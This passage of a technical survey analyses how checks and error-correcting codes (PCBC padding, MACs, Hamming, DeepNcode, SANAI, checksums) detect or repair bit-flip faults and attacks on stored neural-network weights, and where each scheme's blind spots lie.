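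PCBC with this padding check detected 99.4 per cent of single bit flips in a network with 283 weights and 99.9 per cent in a digit classifier with 3.3 million weights. It also detected nearly all faults of 10 to 500 flips. A scrambled last block passes as valid padding about once in 256 times, because a final byte of 1 is enough. This rate roughly matches the share of faults missed in the small network.

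Both networks used floating-point weights, which gave the device a second way to detect faults, because scrambled weights often produced "not a number" (NaN) values during inference. In the larger network, checking for NaN alone detected 75.5 per cent of the single bit flips under PCBC. Integer formats have no NaN value, so an 8-bit integer network would depend on the padding to detect faults.

Deligiannis and colleagues studied random faults and recommend stronger methods against attackers. With PCBC, an attacker can swap two neighbouring encrypted blocks without failing the padding check. As the device decrypts, it carries forward the XOR of all the blocks so far, in both their encrypted and decrypted forms. The two swapped blocks decrypt to nonsense, but XOR gives the same result in any order, so every later block is correct and the check passes.

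### Keyed codes

A message authentication code is a short value that a device computes from data and a secret key. An attacker without the key cannot work out the right code for altered data and has to guess. Each guess at a 64-bit code has a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of being right. At a thousand attempts a minute, success would take about 35 billion years on average. Guessing an 8-bit value, such as a single HASHTAG hash, would take about 15 seconds at the same rate if the device kept allowing attempts.

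The key matters when an attacker can change both the weights and the stored code. With an ordinary hash, the attacker could alter a weight, compute the new hash and write it over the old one. If the reference is in memory that the attacker cannot change, a cryptographic hash without a key is enough. Even with a key, the code has to cover more than the data. Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020), in *MgX*, a design for protecting accelerators' external memory, compute

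code = *H*ₖ(data, address, version number)

where *H*ₖ is a hash function that uses the key *k*. Including the address stops an attacker from moving a valid block, together with its code, to another place. The version number prevents replay, in which the attacker restores an old block along with its old code. For example, someone with access to a device's external memory chip could bring back last year's network after an update had fixed a weakness in it.

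The version number helps only if the attacker cannot restore the old number too. General-purpose processors often keep a version number for each small block in external memory, and protect these numbers with a tree of hashes whose top value stays on the chip. Intel's SGX, a protected area for programs, uses a 56-bit number for every 64 bytes, which adds 11 per cent to storage. Reading the numbers and parts of the tree also takes time.

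Neural networks allow a simpler solution because the weights do not change between updates. Hua and colleagues keep one version number for the whole model on the chip, so they need neither the stored numbers nor the tree. They also use one code for each large piece of data that the accelerator loads. These changes cut the slowdown from 20–30 per cent to less than 1 per cent. *GuardNN* (2020) also matches its block size to the way the accelerator moves data.

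Larger blocks save memory but delay the check, because the device cannot verify a block until it has read all of it. The table shows the trade-off for 64-bit codes on the 87 KB network from the first section.

| Block size | Number of codes | Extra storage | Data read before the first check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 1,360 | 10.9 KB | 64 bytes |
| 1,024 bytes | 85 | 680 bytes | 1,024 bytes |
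| Whole network | 1 | 8 bytes | 87 KB |

The device can wait for the check before using a block, which adds delay and needs fast memory to hold the data, or it can start computing at once and withhold the result until the check passes. *Seculator* (2022) uses one check per layer. It computes a code for each 64-byte block as the accelerator reads it and combines the codes by XOR, so it does not need to store each one. Because XOR ignores order, each code must depend on the block's position, or swapped blocks would pass the check.

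Xuan, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design*, point out that checking whole layers can also lead to repeated work or missed errors, because accelerators split layers into overlapping pieces and may read some data several times. Their design, like the earlier *SeDA* (2025), uses codes at several levels, from small blocks up to a layer or more. In simulations, the 2026 design ran 12 per cent faster than earlier protected accelerators.

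These designs assume that the attacker can change anything outside the chip but nothing inside it. This assumption fits Rowhammer and tampering with external memory, but most of the lasers, pulses and glitches in the earlier experiments acted inside the chip. A microcontroller would also have to compute the codes on the same processor that runs the network, and none of these papers measured how long that would take.

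The device's storage for reference values raises a similar problem. RADAR and HASHTAG store them in on-chip SRAM, and *BARE-AI* argues that a few kilobytes there are much safer than many megabytes in DRAM, which is true for Rowhammer. An electromagnetic pulse can corrupt SRAM too, although a damaged reference would usually cause a false alarm rather than hide an altered weight.

### When the check runs

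Even a perfect check detects a change only when it runs. Checking at start-up is simplest but does little against faults in working memory. The Rowhammer flips in *DeepHammer* generally disappeared when the machine restarted, so a start-up check would read a clean copy of the weights. Kučerák and colleagues also fired their pulses at an idle accelerator after the weights had been loaded.

A device can repeat the check while it runs. Suppose that it starts a scan of all the weights every *T* seconds, that each scan takes *d* seconds, and that it reports errors at the end of a scan. In the worst case, a weight changes just after the device has read it as the first weight of a scan. The device reads it again *T* seconds later and reports the error after another *d* seconds. At *r* inferences per second, the number of answers that the altered weight can affect is therefore at most about

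*r*(*T* + *d*)

The scans take up a fraction *d*/*T* of the device's time, so halving the interval doubles the overhead. If one scan of the ten-class network took as long as one inference, about 0.1 seconds, these would be the costs at ten images a second:

| Scan | Share of time | Answers at risk, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Every 10 seconds | 1% | About 100 |
| Every hour | 0.003% | About 36,000 |
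| Only at a monthly restart | Almost none | About 26 million |

An attacker who knows the scan schedule can alter the weights just after one scan and exploit them until the next. Random scan times make this harder to plan, but an attacker who needs only one wrong answer, for example to pass a face-recognition lock, still has a good chance of success if the typical gap between scans is much longer than one inference. *RADAR* cites *DeepHammer* as evidence that runtime attacks can evade periodic checks.

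Checking weights every time the device loads them closes most of this gap. RADAR checks each group of weights after the processor fetches it from DRAM and before the processor uses it. HASHTAG computes its hashes in parallel with inference, so the device must withhold its answer until the hashes are ready.

Such a check works only if the device verifies the copy it uses. If a microcontroller reads a weight from flash once for the check and again for the multiplication, a laser like the one Dumont and colleagues used can corrupt only the second read. The check then passes, but the network uses the wrong weight. A chip with 512 KB of SRAM could instead copy the whole 87 KB network there, verify the copy and compute from it. It would need to verify that copy again before each inference, because data in SRAM can also change between inferences.

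## How do error-correcting codes repair altered weights?

Unlike a signature, an error-correcting code stores enough extra bits for a device to restore an altered weight without a clean copy. The simplest code stores three copies of every bit and takes a majority vote, which triples the storage. Galil and colleagues suggest copying only the sign bits. Two extra copies of each would add 25 per cent to the size of a network with 8-bit weights. Most codes need less space than copying the same bits would, because each extra bit helps to check many others.

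### A small Hamming code

*An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (Raji, Zaree and Soroush, 2025) describes the usual way to build a Hamming code, which corrects one flipped bit. Bit positions are numbered from 1. Positions that are powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) hold check bits, and the others hold data. Four data bits therefore go into positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of a seven-bit codeword. The check bits are set so that XORing the position numbers of every bit equal to 1 gives zero.

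For example, a 4-bit weight of −5 is 1011, which puts ones in positions 3, 6 and 7 of the codeword. In binary, 011 XOR 110 XOR 111 gives 010, which is 2. Setting the check bit in position 2 to 1 brings the result to zero, so the codeword is 0110011. If one bit later flips, the XOR of the positions that hold ones gives the position of the flipped bit.

| Positions flipped | Codeword read | XOR of positions | Decoder's response | Weight afterwards |
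|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0110011 | 0 | None | −5 |
| 6 | 0110001 | 6 | Flips bit 6 back | −5 |
| 3 and 6 | 0100001 | 5 | Flips bit 5 | 5 |
| 3, 5 and 6 | 0100101 | 0 | None | 5 |

With two flips, the decoder changes a correct bit, adding a third error. Memory systems usually guard against this with one more parity bit over the whole codeword. Two flips leave that parity unchanged, so if the XOR is nonzero but the parity is correct, the decoder should report an error instead of attempting a repair. With three flips, the decoder can still accept a wrong weight. In the last row, only the extra parity check would fail, so the decoder would treat the extra parity bit as faulty and accept the weight of 5.

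Longer codewords need proportionally fewer check bits. Standard computer memory uses 8 check bits for every 64 bits of data, an overhead of 12.5 per cent, but it can then correct only one flip among eight 8-bit weights. Raji and colleagues instead protect each 16-bit weight separately with 6 check bits, and set the weight to zero if they detect two flips. They report that with 10 per cent of the bits flipped, this made a digit classifier's accuracy more than 300 per cent higher than correction alone did, but increased chip area by 47.5 per cent. At that error rate, however, about 38 per cent of the 22-bit codewords contain three or more flips, which the code cannot reliably detect.

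### Codes hidden inside the weights

*In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN* (Guan, Ning and colleagues, 2019) describes how to store the check bits inside the weights. In nine image classifiers with 8-bit weights, at most 0.22 per cent of the weights had a magnitude of 64 or more. The top two bits of any weight from −64 to 63 are equal. For example, 5 is 00000101 and −5 is 11111011. The second bit of such a weight can therefore hold a check bit, and the device can later restore the original value by copying the first (sign) bit.

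Eight weights take up 64 bits. If the first seven are small, each frees one bit, and seven bits are enough for a code that corrects one flip in the block and detects two. Large weights occur at all positions in a trained network, so the developer has to retrain it, clipping the first seven weights of each block to the permitted range after every step. SqueezeNet's accuracy fell to 11.5 per cent after the first step but recovered to 57.1 per cent, close to its original level.

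Guan and colleagues report that their scheme protects weights about as well as the standard memory code and uses no extra memory. They designed it for random faults, and it protects only the weights. The 32-bit biases, where a single bit flip can do far more damage, have no check bits.

The layout of the codewords affects whether a code can repair errors from a laser attack on flash reads. Dumont and colleagues used a laser that affected the same bit of each 32-bit word. A 64-bit codeword spans two words, so laser shots during both reads could cause two errors, which this code detects but cannot repair. If the laser hit only one read, the decoder would repair the weight, provided the processor then used the decoded copy.

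*Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* (Fuengfusin and Tamukoh, 2024) describes value-aware parity, a later hidden code that corrects two flips in 64 bits. It stores check bits in two redundant bits of each small weight. In larger weights, the check bits replace the two lowest bits, which slightly reduces precision.

*SANAI* compares such schemes under bursts of errors that affect 6 per cent of the bits. Value-aware parity kept 58 per cent of the networks' normal accuracy on average, and two versions of E3-CODE, a 2026 code, kept 72 and 94 per cent. SANAI kept 97 per cent, but its developers tested it on their own networks, most of which were more accurate, and took the other figures from an earlier paper.

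### DeepNcode

An ordinary 4-bit weight uses all 16 possible bit patterns, so any flip produces another valid weight. *DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024) replaces each weight with a longer codeword. Seven bits give 128 patterns, but only 16 of them represent weights, and any two of those 16 differ in at least three bits.

DeepNcode simulated 7,500 attacks of three kinds to decide which codeword should stand for which weight. Over 70 per cent of the changes to 4-bit weights, and 80 per cent of those to 8-bit weights, involved the sign bit. Weights that differ only in that bit therefore get codewords that are as different as possible. For example, 5 and −3 are normally stored as 0101 and 1101, so a single bit flip turns one into the other. DeepNcode stores them as 0101110 and 1010001, which differ in all seven bits.

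Velčický and colleagues calculate that attacks need on average 6.6 to 7.6 times as many bit flips for 4-bit networks and 11.3 to 12.4 times as many for 8-bit networks. They took the weight changes from the recorded attacks and counted how many flips the same changes would need under the new code, but did not rerun the attacks against it.

An attacker who knows the code could choose changes that need fewer bit flips. Turning 5 into −8, stored as 1111111, takes only three flips and changes the weight by 13 steps instead of 8. For all the codes tested, the guaranteed minimum is three or four flips per changed weight.

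An attacker may need fewer than three flips if the decoder corrects errors. In the seven-bit code, every invalid pattern is one flip away from exactly one codeword, and a correcting decoder replaces the pattern with that codeword. The attacker can therefore turn 5 into −8 with two flips, because the decoder makes the third. A decoder that only reports errors forces the attacker to make all three flips, but it cannot repair altered weights.

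DeepNcode increases the memory needed for weights by 50 to 75 per cent in 8-bit networks and by 75 to 125 per cent in 4-bit ones. On a desktop computer, decoding a 4-bit ResNet20 took 0.31 milliseconds, compared with 0.83 milliseconds for an inference. Velčický and colleagues suggest decoding only once every 1,000 inferences because Rowhammer flips bits slowly. They estimate that an attack needing about 36 flips would take 11 seconds, but at the rate they cite, 0.31 flips per second, it would take about two minutes.

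That argument does not apply to a laser or an electromagnetic pulse. Any decoded weights left in memory between decodings are also unprotected. Velčický and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot disturb the decoding routine because it is stored in flash, but an attacker could still make the processor skip instructions in it.

### How SANAI chooses what to protect

*SANAI*, published in November 2026, uses BCH codes, which extend Hamming codes to correct several errors per codeword. Each additional correctable error takes about seven more check bits in codewords of up to 127 bits. SANAI's stronger code corrects 12 errors and uses 88 check bits for 48 bits of data. Applying it to every bit would nearly triple the memory, so SANAI protects only the bits that matter most.

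The developer finds the sensitive layers by flipping 2 per cent of the bits in one layer at a time and measuring the loss of accuracy. SANAI then protects the most sensitive layers, up to a set share of the weights, usually about 20 per cent for networks trained on small images and 40 per cent for ImageNet networks. The sensitive layers tend to be early or narrow ones with few weights.

Within these layers, the code covers only the top bits of each weight. Each codeword holds either the top four bits of 12 weights or the top three bits of 16. When the top four bits are correct, errors in the lower four can change a weight by at most 15 of its 256 steps.

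SANAI hides the check bits, scrambled with a secret key, in the low bits of weights in the less sensitive layers, called carrier layers. Each carrier weight holds up to five check bits. Storing them there takes no extra memory but limits how much of the network the code can cover. Protecting three bits of a weight takes 3 × 88/48 = 5.5 check bits, so at most 5 / (5 + 5.5), or 48 per cent, of the weights can be protected. Protecting four bits lowers the limit to about 41 per cent.

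| Scheme | Weight format | Extra memory | Errors it can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard memory code | Any | 12.5% | 1 in 64 bits |
| Raji and colleagues | 16-bit | 37.5% | 1 per weight |
| Guan and colleagues | 8-bit | None | 1 in 8 weights |
| Velčický and colleagues | 8-bit | 50–75% | 1 per weight |
| Velčický and colleagues | 4-bit | 75–125% | 1 per weight |
| *SANAI*, stronger code | 8-bit | None | 12 in the top bits of 12 or 16 weights |

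The key also determines which weights share a codeword. An attacker without the key may know which weights are most damaging to alter but cannot tell which of them share a codeword.

### Random errors

Suppose that each of the *n* bits in a codeword flips independently with probability *p*. The number of flips, *X*, then follows a binomial distribution, written *X* ~ Bin(*n*, *p*). A code that corrects *t* errors fails with probability

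P(*X* > *t*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where the sum runs from *i* = *t* + 1 to *n*, and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* of the *n* bits. For *n* = 48, *t* = 12 and *p* = 0.06, a codeword has about three flips on average and the probability of failure is 3.4 × 10⁻⁶. ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 has about 135,000 protected codewords, so on average fewer than one fails. At *p* = 0.12, the probability is 0.0035 and about 470 fail.

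The accuracies in *SANAI* fit this pattern for some networks, but others do much worse at 12 per cent:

| Network and dataset | No errors | 6% of bits flipped | 12% of bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 95.1% | 94.5% | 93.1% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 82.8% | 82.4% | 80.9% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 85.6% | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-100 | 62.9% | 62.0% | 53.2% |
| ResNet18 with learned scale factors, CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 78.6% | 27.4% |

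The abstract's claim that accuracy stays within about one percentage point of normal at error rates up to 12 per cent is therefore too broad. Protecting twice as many weights raised the last figure to 85.8 per cent.

These tests also assume that errors hit only the protected layers and not the carrier layers, so *n* is 48 and excludes the check bits. When errors also hit the carrier layers, ResNet18's accuracy at a 12 per cent error rate was 89.3 per cent. This is still surprisingly high. A codeword and its check bits total 136 bits, so about 16 would be wrong on average, and most codewords should fail. The paper attributes the result to scattering the check bits, but scattering does not reduce the number of independent random errors.

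The assumption may hold for Rowhammer, which flips only a few scattered bits. But in a small network, an electromagnetic pulse like those in *The Weight of a Bit* would hit the protected and carrier layers at the same time.

### Chosen errors

Attackers tend to concentrate flips on a few sensitive weights, which can put more errors in a codeword than the code can correct. SANAI was tested against this with 500 flips in ResNet18 for CIFAR-10, chosen by the progressive bit search. A weaker code, which corrects four errors in the top bits of 24 weights, protected 10 per cent of the weights.

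When each codeword held neighbouring weights, the 500 flips left 22 codewords with too many errors to correct, and one had 14 errors. Accuracy was 10.1 per cent, the same as without protection. With the secret arrangement, the same flips caused at most three errors in any codeword, and accuracy was 94.9 per cent.

Other networks did not recover. In ResNet18 for ImageNet, the decoder repaired every protected codeword, but accuracy was only 1.5 per cent because the attack had also damaged the unprotected 90 per cent of the weights. EfficientNet-B0 stayed at 10.3 per cent on CIFAR-10, even with the stronger code. As in the tests of HASHTAG, the search was not designed to avoid the protected layers.

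In a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, recovery depended on which layers were protected. Ten flips in one layer reduced the model's score on a broad multiple-choice exam from 71 to 27 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Protecting 10 or 20 per cent of the weights did not cover that layer, and the score did not recover. Protecting 30 per cent covered it, and the score returned to 71 per cent. The language-model experiments neither protected nor tested faults in the matrices that convert words into numbers and back.

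When a codeword holds 12 weights, the stronger code can correct any sign-bit flips in it, because each weight has one sign bit and the code can correct up to 12 errors per codeword. To overload a codeword, an attacker has to cause at least 13 errors, which means flipping more than one bit in at least one weight. SANAI restored the 8-billion-parameter model exactly after more than a million sign-bit flips, all in protected layers.

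An attacker with the key knows which weights share a codeword and can place the 13 errors deliberately. The table shows the effect on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, after SANAI tries to repair it. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and the undamaged model has a perplexity of 17.65.

| Errors | Neighbouring weights grouped | Secret arrangement, no key | Secret arrangement, attacker has key |
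|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 48.1 | 17.65 | 50.4 |
| 260 | 769 | 17.65 | 137 |
| 650 | 37,635 | 17.65 | 1,170 |
| 1,300 | 93,819 | 17.65 | 312,778 |

The paper says each error does less damage in this case than with neighbouring weights, but this is true only in the middle two rows. An attacker who has the key and can write to both kinds of layer could also change a weight and store matching check bits, so the decoder would detect no error.

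### The hardware checker and the decoder

SANAI reports a chip area of 0.41 per cent for a hardware checker, but its accuracy results come from a separate software decoder that uses different codes.

| | Hardware checker | Software decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Bits covered | Top seven bits of every weight | Top bits of weights in sensitive layers |
| Grouping | 16 consecutive weights | Secret arrangement in the attack tests |
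| Check bits | In the lowest bits of the same weights | Mostly in carrier layers |
| Response to an error | Raises a flag | Repairs up to 4 or 12 errors per codeword |
| Evidence | Circuit design for a network with 140,384 weights | Simulated faults in image and language models |

The checker reads weights on their way to an accelerator with 64 multiply-and-add units, and it detects any one to four bit flips in a block. *SANAI* reports the checker's area from design software, not from a manufactured chip. The checker increases the accelerator's dynamic power by 0.63 per cent and adds no delay. However, it does not stop the calculation, so the device would have to withhold its output until the software had repaired the weights.

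A hardware version of the error correction needed a buffer as large as the whole weight memory, and it wrongly repaired blocks with three errors 47 per cent of the time.

The checker XORs its check bits with secret bits, and this scheme has the same weakness as counter-mode encryption. Without knowing the secret bits, an attacker who knows the code can flip a sign bit along with the 4 to 14 check bits that depend on it, and the block will still pass the check. Rowhammer could rarely flip exactly those bits, but the paper also considers attackers who control the software that handles the weights, and they could write any bits they chose.

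### Codes on an Arduino

None of the schemes above ran on a microcontroller. *Dependability analysis of neural networks implemented in Arduino* (Gracia-Morán, Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) tested several codes on an Arduino Uno, the board that Ahmadi and colleagues used for MAED. The network has five hidden neurons and steers a small robot using three distance sensors.

| Weight format | Inference without a code | Inference with a code | Increase |
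|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer | 2.9 ms | 3.6–3.7 ms | 22–26% |
| 32-bit floating point | 2.6 ms | 13.3–14.1 ms | 415–448% |

For 8-bit weights, the codes added 400 to 500 bytes to the program and used 42 more bytes of working memory. Even the slowest version was fast enough for the robot, whose motors take about 750 milliseconds to carry out a command.

The team then flipped one to eight adjacent bits at every position in every weight and counted a change of more than 5 per cent in an output as a failure. Two of the three codes for 8-bit weights prevented all failures from one flip or two adjacent flips. The third, which protects only the top four bits, had a failure rate of about 2.5 per cent. With three adjacent flips, the rate was between 7 and 9 per cent for all three codes. Gracia-Morán and colleagues do not explain what total these percentages are based on, so they are hard to compare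 with the results for the unprotected network.

The increase in running time could be smaller for larger networks. The robot's network uses each weight only once per inference, but the ten-class image network from the first section uses each weight more than a hundred times on average. If the device had enough SRAM to hold the decoded weights, it could decode each weight once and reuse it. However, a fault in the SRAM copy would remain until the weight was decoded again.

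Codes that protect stored bits cannot repair errors in the arithmetic. *Repair Brain Damage* (2026) proposes a code over real numbers that is meant to correct errors in both storage and arithmetic.

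## Do two layers of protection add up, and can one check do both jobs?

Two checks that each miss 1 per cent of faults will together miss 1 fault in 10,000 only if they cover the same faults and miss them independently. Weight protection and computational error detection mostly cover different faults, so one usually can't catch a fault that the other misses.

### When miss rates multiply

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give the general rule for two programs that look for intruders in a computer system. The same mathematics applies to hardware faults. For a particular fault *x*, let *m*₁(*x*) and *m*₂(*x*) be the probabilities that check 1 and check 2 miss it. If the misses are independent for that fault, both checks miss it with probability *m*₁(*x*)*m*₂(*x*). Averaging over all faults, weighted by how often each occurs, gives

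P(both miss) = Σ P(*x*) *m*₁(*x*) *m*₂(*x*) = *M*₁*M*₂ + cov(*m*₁, *m*₂)

where *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the average miss rates. The covariance is positive if the two checks tend to miss the same faults, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

Multiplying the averages is therefore correct only when the covariance is zero, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that designers can rarely justify assuming this. In some experiments with separately written versions of the same program, the covariance was far larger than the product of the averages.

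A parity bit or a plain checksum either always catches a given fault or always misses it. When two such checks are combined, the protection the second adds depends on how many faults both miss. If each misses 1 per cent of the faults in a block of memory, together they could miss anywhere from none to the full 1 per cent. A second plain sum over the same weights adds no protection because it misses exactly the same faults as the first.

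### Average faults and chosen faults

A hypothetical device has a weight check that detects 99 per cent of faults in stored weights and an arithmetic check that detects 99 per cent of faults in the layers' sums. The arithmetic check computes its reference from the weights in memory, so it cannot detect an altered weight. Neither check covers the final choice of class. In this example, 90 per cent of random faults hit the weights, 9 per cent hit the arithmetic and 1 per cent hit the final choice.

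| Location of the fault | Share of random faults | Weight check misses | Arithmetic check misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | 90% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Layer arithmetic | 9% | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Final choice of class | 1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average over random faults | | 10.9% | 91.1% | 2.0% |

The pair detects 98.0 per cent of random faults, well short of 99.99 per cent but more than the 90.1 per cent that two independent checks with the same averages would detect. The covariance between the two checks is negative because each is strong where the other is weak, which is how Littlewood and Strigini suggest choosing layers of defence. But an attacker who can corrupt the final choice of class evades both checks every time.

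A device can meet safety standards for random faults and still have this problem. ISO 26262, a road-vehicle standard cited by Hari and colleagues, requires a system to withstand at least 90, 97 or 99 per cent of single faults, depending on the safety level. The device in the example would meet the 97 per cent requirement.

The example also shows why random faults and attacks call for different improvements. Against random faults, raising the weight check's coverage to 99.99 per cent would lower the average miss rate from 2.0 to 1.1 per cent, and adding a 99 per cent check on the final choice would lower it to 1.0 per cent. The better weight check would leave the best attack's success rate at 100 per cent, while the check on the final choice would reduce it to 1 per cent. An attacker making a thousand independent attempts a minute would still succeed after six seconds on average.

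MAED would add very little against random faults in large image classifiers. According to Hari and colleagues, activation functions account for only 0.6 per cent of the operations in ResNet18 and 1.1 per cent in ResNet50. If the arithmetic check in the example covered only activation functions, and arithmetic faults were spread evenly over ResNet18's operations, the two checks together would miss 10.8 per cent of random faults, compared with 10.9 per cent for the weight check alone. MAED is more useful against an attacker, because it covers activation functions, which lasers have hit in practice.

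A check can cover a location and still always miss certain faults there. *SANAI* tested two designs for its hardware checker by injecting 8,774 faults at each of the eight bit positions. One design used a parity that stays the same when a weight changes by 128 steps, as it does when its sign bit flips, so it misses those flips. A check that caught every flip in the other seven positions but none in the sign bit would detect 87.5 per cent of random flips, but none of those that the progressive bit search chose in the *RADAR* tests on ResNet20, which were all in sign bits. *SANAI* chose the other design, which detects any single flip, as its main one.

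For these reasons, average coverage is a poor measure of security. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring a defence separately for each category of attack, since attackers decide how often each category occurs. The lowest of those results is the most useful figure.

### One checksum for weights and arithmetic

A single checksum can check both the stored weights and the arithmetic if its reference comes from the original weights. In the earlier example, with *W* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and *x* = [5, 6], the outputs 17 and 39 add up to 56. This matches the value calculated from the column sums 4 and 6, which is 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 = 56.

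Now suppose one bit flips in memory and turns the stored 3 into 67. The second output becomes 67 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 359, and the outputs add up to 376. If the developer computed the column sums before deployment, the predicted total is still 56, so the check detects the error. But if the device computes the column sums from the altered weights, the first one is 1 + 67 = 68. The predicted total is then 68 × 5 + 6 × 6 = 376, which matches the outputs, so the check misses the error.

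| Fault | Sum of outputs | Prediction, sums made before deployment | Prediction, sums made at runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 56, pass | 56, pass |
| Stored weight 3 becomes 67 | 376 | 56, error | 376, pass |
| Output 17 becomes 19 | 58 | 56, error | 56, error |
| Stored input 5 becomes 7 | 64 | 64, pass | 64, pass |

Column sums made before deployment can also reveal weights that are wrong for only one read, like those in the laser experiments of Dumont and colleagues, because the outputs no longer match the prediction. Column sums made at runtime miss such an error if the program reads each weight once and uses that copy for both the layer and the sums, but they catch it if the program reads the weight again for the sums and gets the correct value.

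The check also has better timing than a periodic scan, because the device checks the weights during the inference that uses them and can withhold the answer if it finds an error. The check cannot detect an altered weight whose input is zero, but that weight doesn't affect the output until its input is nonzero, and the check can then detect it.

A mismatch does not show whether the weights or the arithmetic went wrong. The device could rerun the layer and accept the result if the check passes the second time. If the check fails again, the device could reload the weights.

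The column sums also need protection. In the example, an attacker who turns the 3 into 67 could also turn the stored column sum of 4 into 68 with one more bit flip. The prediction would then be 376 and the check would pass. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 100 outputs has 1,000 column sums, which take up about 2 KB at 16 bits each, compared with 100 KB for the weights.

Some programs compute the sums at runtime to save time. When the method of Kosaian and Rashmi selects the per-thread check for a layer, each thread recomputes the sums from the weights it has just loaded, because fetching stored sums would add to the memory traffic. The whole-product check can use sums computed before deployment. The choice of check thus determines which layers can reveal altered weights. Kosaian and Rashmi assume a single arithmetic fault and memory with its own error-correcting codes, so their method does not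 need to detect altered weights. But a developer who wants the checksum to protect the weights as well cannot choose between the checks by speed alone.

### A smaller checksum and its blind spot

Li, Huang and colleagues at Facebook (2021) measured how well one checksum detects both computation errors and corrupted weights in 8-bit networks that recommend content (*Efficient Soft-Error Detection for Low-precision Deep Learning Recommendation Models*). They summed the weights instead of the inputs partly because weights stay in memory much longer and so have more time to become corrupted.

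The method stores only each sum's remainder after division by 127, so that it fits within 8 bits. The device then compares the remainders of the predicted and actual totals. An error goes undetected if it changes the total by a multiple of 127. A single bit flip in an output changes the total by a power of two, which is never a multiple of 127, so the check always catches it.

A bit flip in a weight changes the total by a power of two multiplied by the input. Since 127 is prime, the check misses the flip only if the input is a multiple of 127, which for inputs from 0 to 255 means 0, 127 or 254. If all inputs are equally likely, the check should catch at least 253 of every 256 flips, or 98.8 per cent.

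In simulations, the check caught 2,663 of 2,800 random flips in weights (95.1 per cent) and all 2,800 random flips in outputs. It raised no false alarms in 2,800 runs without faults. Li and colleagues do not explain why it caught fewer weight flips than predicted. One possible reason is that zero inputs were more common than the calculation assumes. The check added less than 20 per cent to the running time for each of the 28 matrix shapes tested, and less than 10 per cent for 17 of them.

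These results are for random flips, and an attacker who chose which bits to flip could evade the check much more often. For example, flipping the sign bit and the lowest bit of the weight 4 turns 00000100 into 10000101, which is −123. This changes the weight by −127, so the total changes by a multiple of 127 for every input and the check never detects it. The same two flips work on any weight that is positive and even or negative and odd. A device that stored the full sums would detect this change whenever the input was not zero.

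Li and colleagues also used precomputed sums to check large tables of 8-bit numbers. The network looks up rows in these tables and adds them together. Each row has floating-point scale factors, so this check needs a tolerance. The check detected 99.5 per cent of flips in the upper four bits and 47 per cent in the lower four, and it raised false alarms in 9.5 per cent of fault-free runs.

### Which stored values each checksum covers

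A layer reads two kinds of data from memory, weights and inputs, and a checksum can cover either or both. Hari and colleagues compare three versions for convolution. Two are the extra-filter and single-total checks described earlier. The third, an input-only check, adds up the input values that each filter weight multiplies and applies the filters to these sums.

| | Extra-filter check | Input-only check | Single-total check |
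|---|---|---|---|
| Filter sums | Made before deployment | Not needed | Made before deployment |
| Input sums | Not needed | Made in each inference | Made in each inference |
| Needs a larger convolution | Yes | No | No |
| Covers the arithmetic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Covers filters in memory and in transit | Yes | No | Yes |
| Covers inputs in memory and in transit | No | Yes | Yes |

The input-only check misses altered weights because both sides of its comparison use the same wrong filter. Hari and colleagues did not pursue it, since the single-total check covers more and should take about as long.

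If error-correcting codes or parity already protect the memory well, they recommend the extra-filter check, provided that the developer has removed enough less useful filters to make room for the extra ones. Otherwise they recommend the single-total check. Their particle-beam tests support only part of this advice. With the GPU's on-chip error correction turned on, the single-total check detected every wrong output, but the team did not have enough beam time to test the extra-filter check in the same way.

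The advice is also less reliable against an attacker. An attacker can flip more bits than a memory code can handle, and the code does not cover values that change after decoding. The single-total check covers more locations but makes only one comparison for the whole layer, so an error of 2 at one position in the image and −2 at another would cancel out. The extra-filter check compares the totals at each position separately, so it would catch both errors.

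### Relations built into the stored weights

The code in *Repair Brain Damage* makes the checksum part of the network itself. The developer adjusts a layer's weights so that the last row equals the negated sum of the other rows. The layer's outputs then add up to zero for any input. In the example, a third neuron with weights −4 and −6 would output −56, and 17 + 39 − 56 = 0. The sum becomes 320 if the stored weight 3 changes to 67, and 2 if a fault changes the output 17 to 19.

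This check uses only additions and needs no stored reference. It also adds no parameters, because the last row belongs to one of the network's own neurons. However, training can no longer set that neuron's weights freely.

Repairing a weight is much harder than detecting a fault. The developer imposes hundreds of further random constraints on the weights before deployment. After an alarm, the device searches for the smallest total change to the weights that would explain the violated constraints, and reverses it. The code can only detect arithmetic errors, so correcting them requires computing the layer again.

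The code was tested on the first layer of a digit classifier, which has 200,704 weights, and the last layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has 5,120. Both networks kept nearly their normal accuracy with up to 210 wrong weights and two small arithmetic errors, all random and simulated. The paper argues that undetected errors have "measure 0", meaning that a random real-valued error almost never satisfies the constraints exactly. That argument does not cover an attacker, who could raise one weight by 64 and lower another in the same column by 64, leaving the sum of the outputs at zero.

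The code would also be hard to use on a microcontroller. In an 8-bit network, the negated sum of 255 weights may not fit in a byte. The digit classifier's layer has 500 random constraints for each group of 3,584 weights. Even if all the groups share the same constraints, these contain 1.8 million coefficients, about nine times the number of weights in the layer. The device would have to store the coefficients or regenerate them for each repair.

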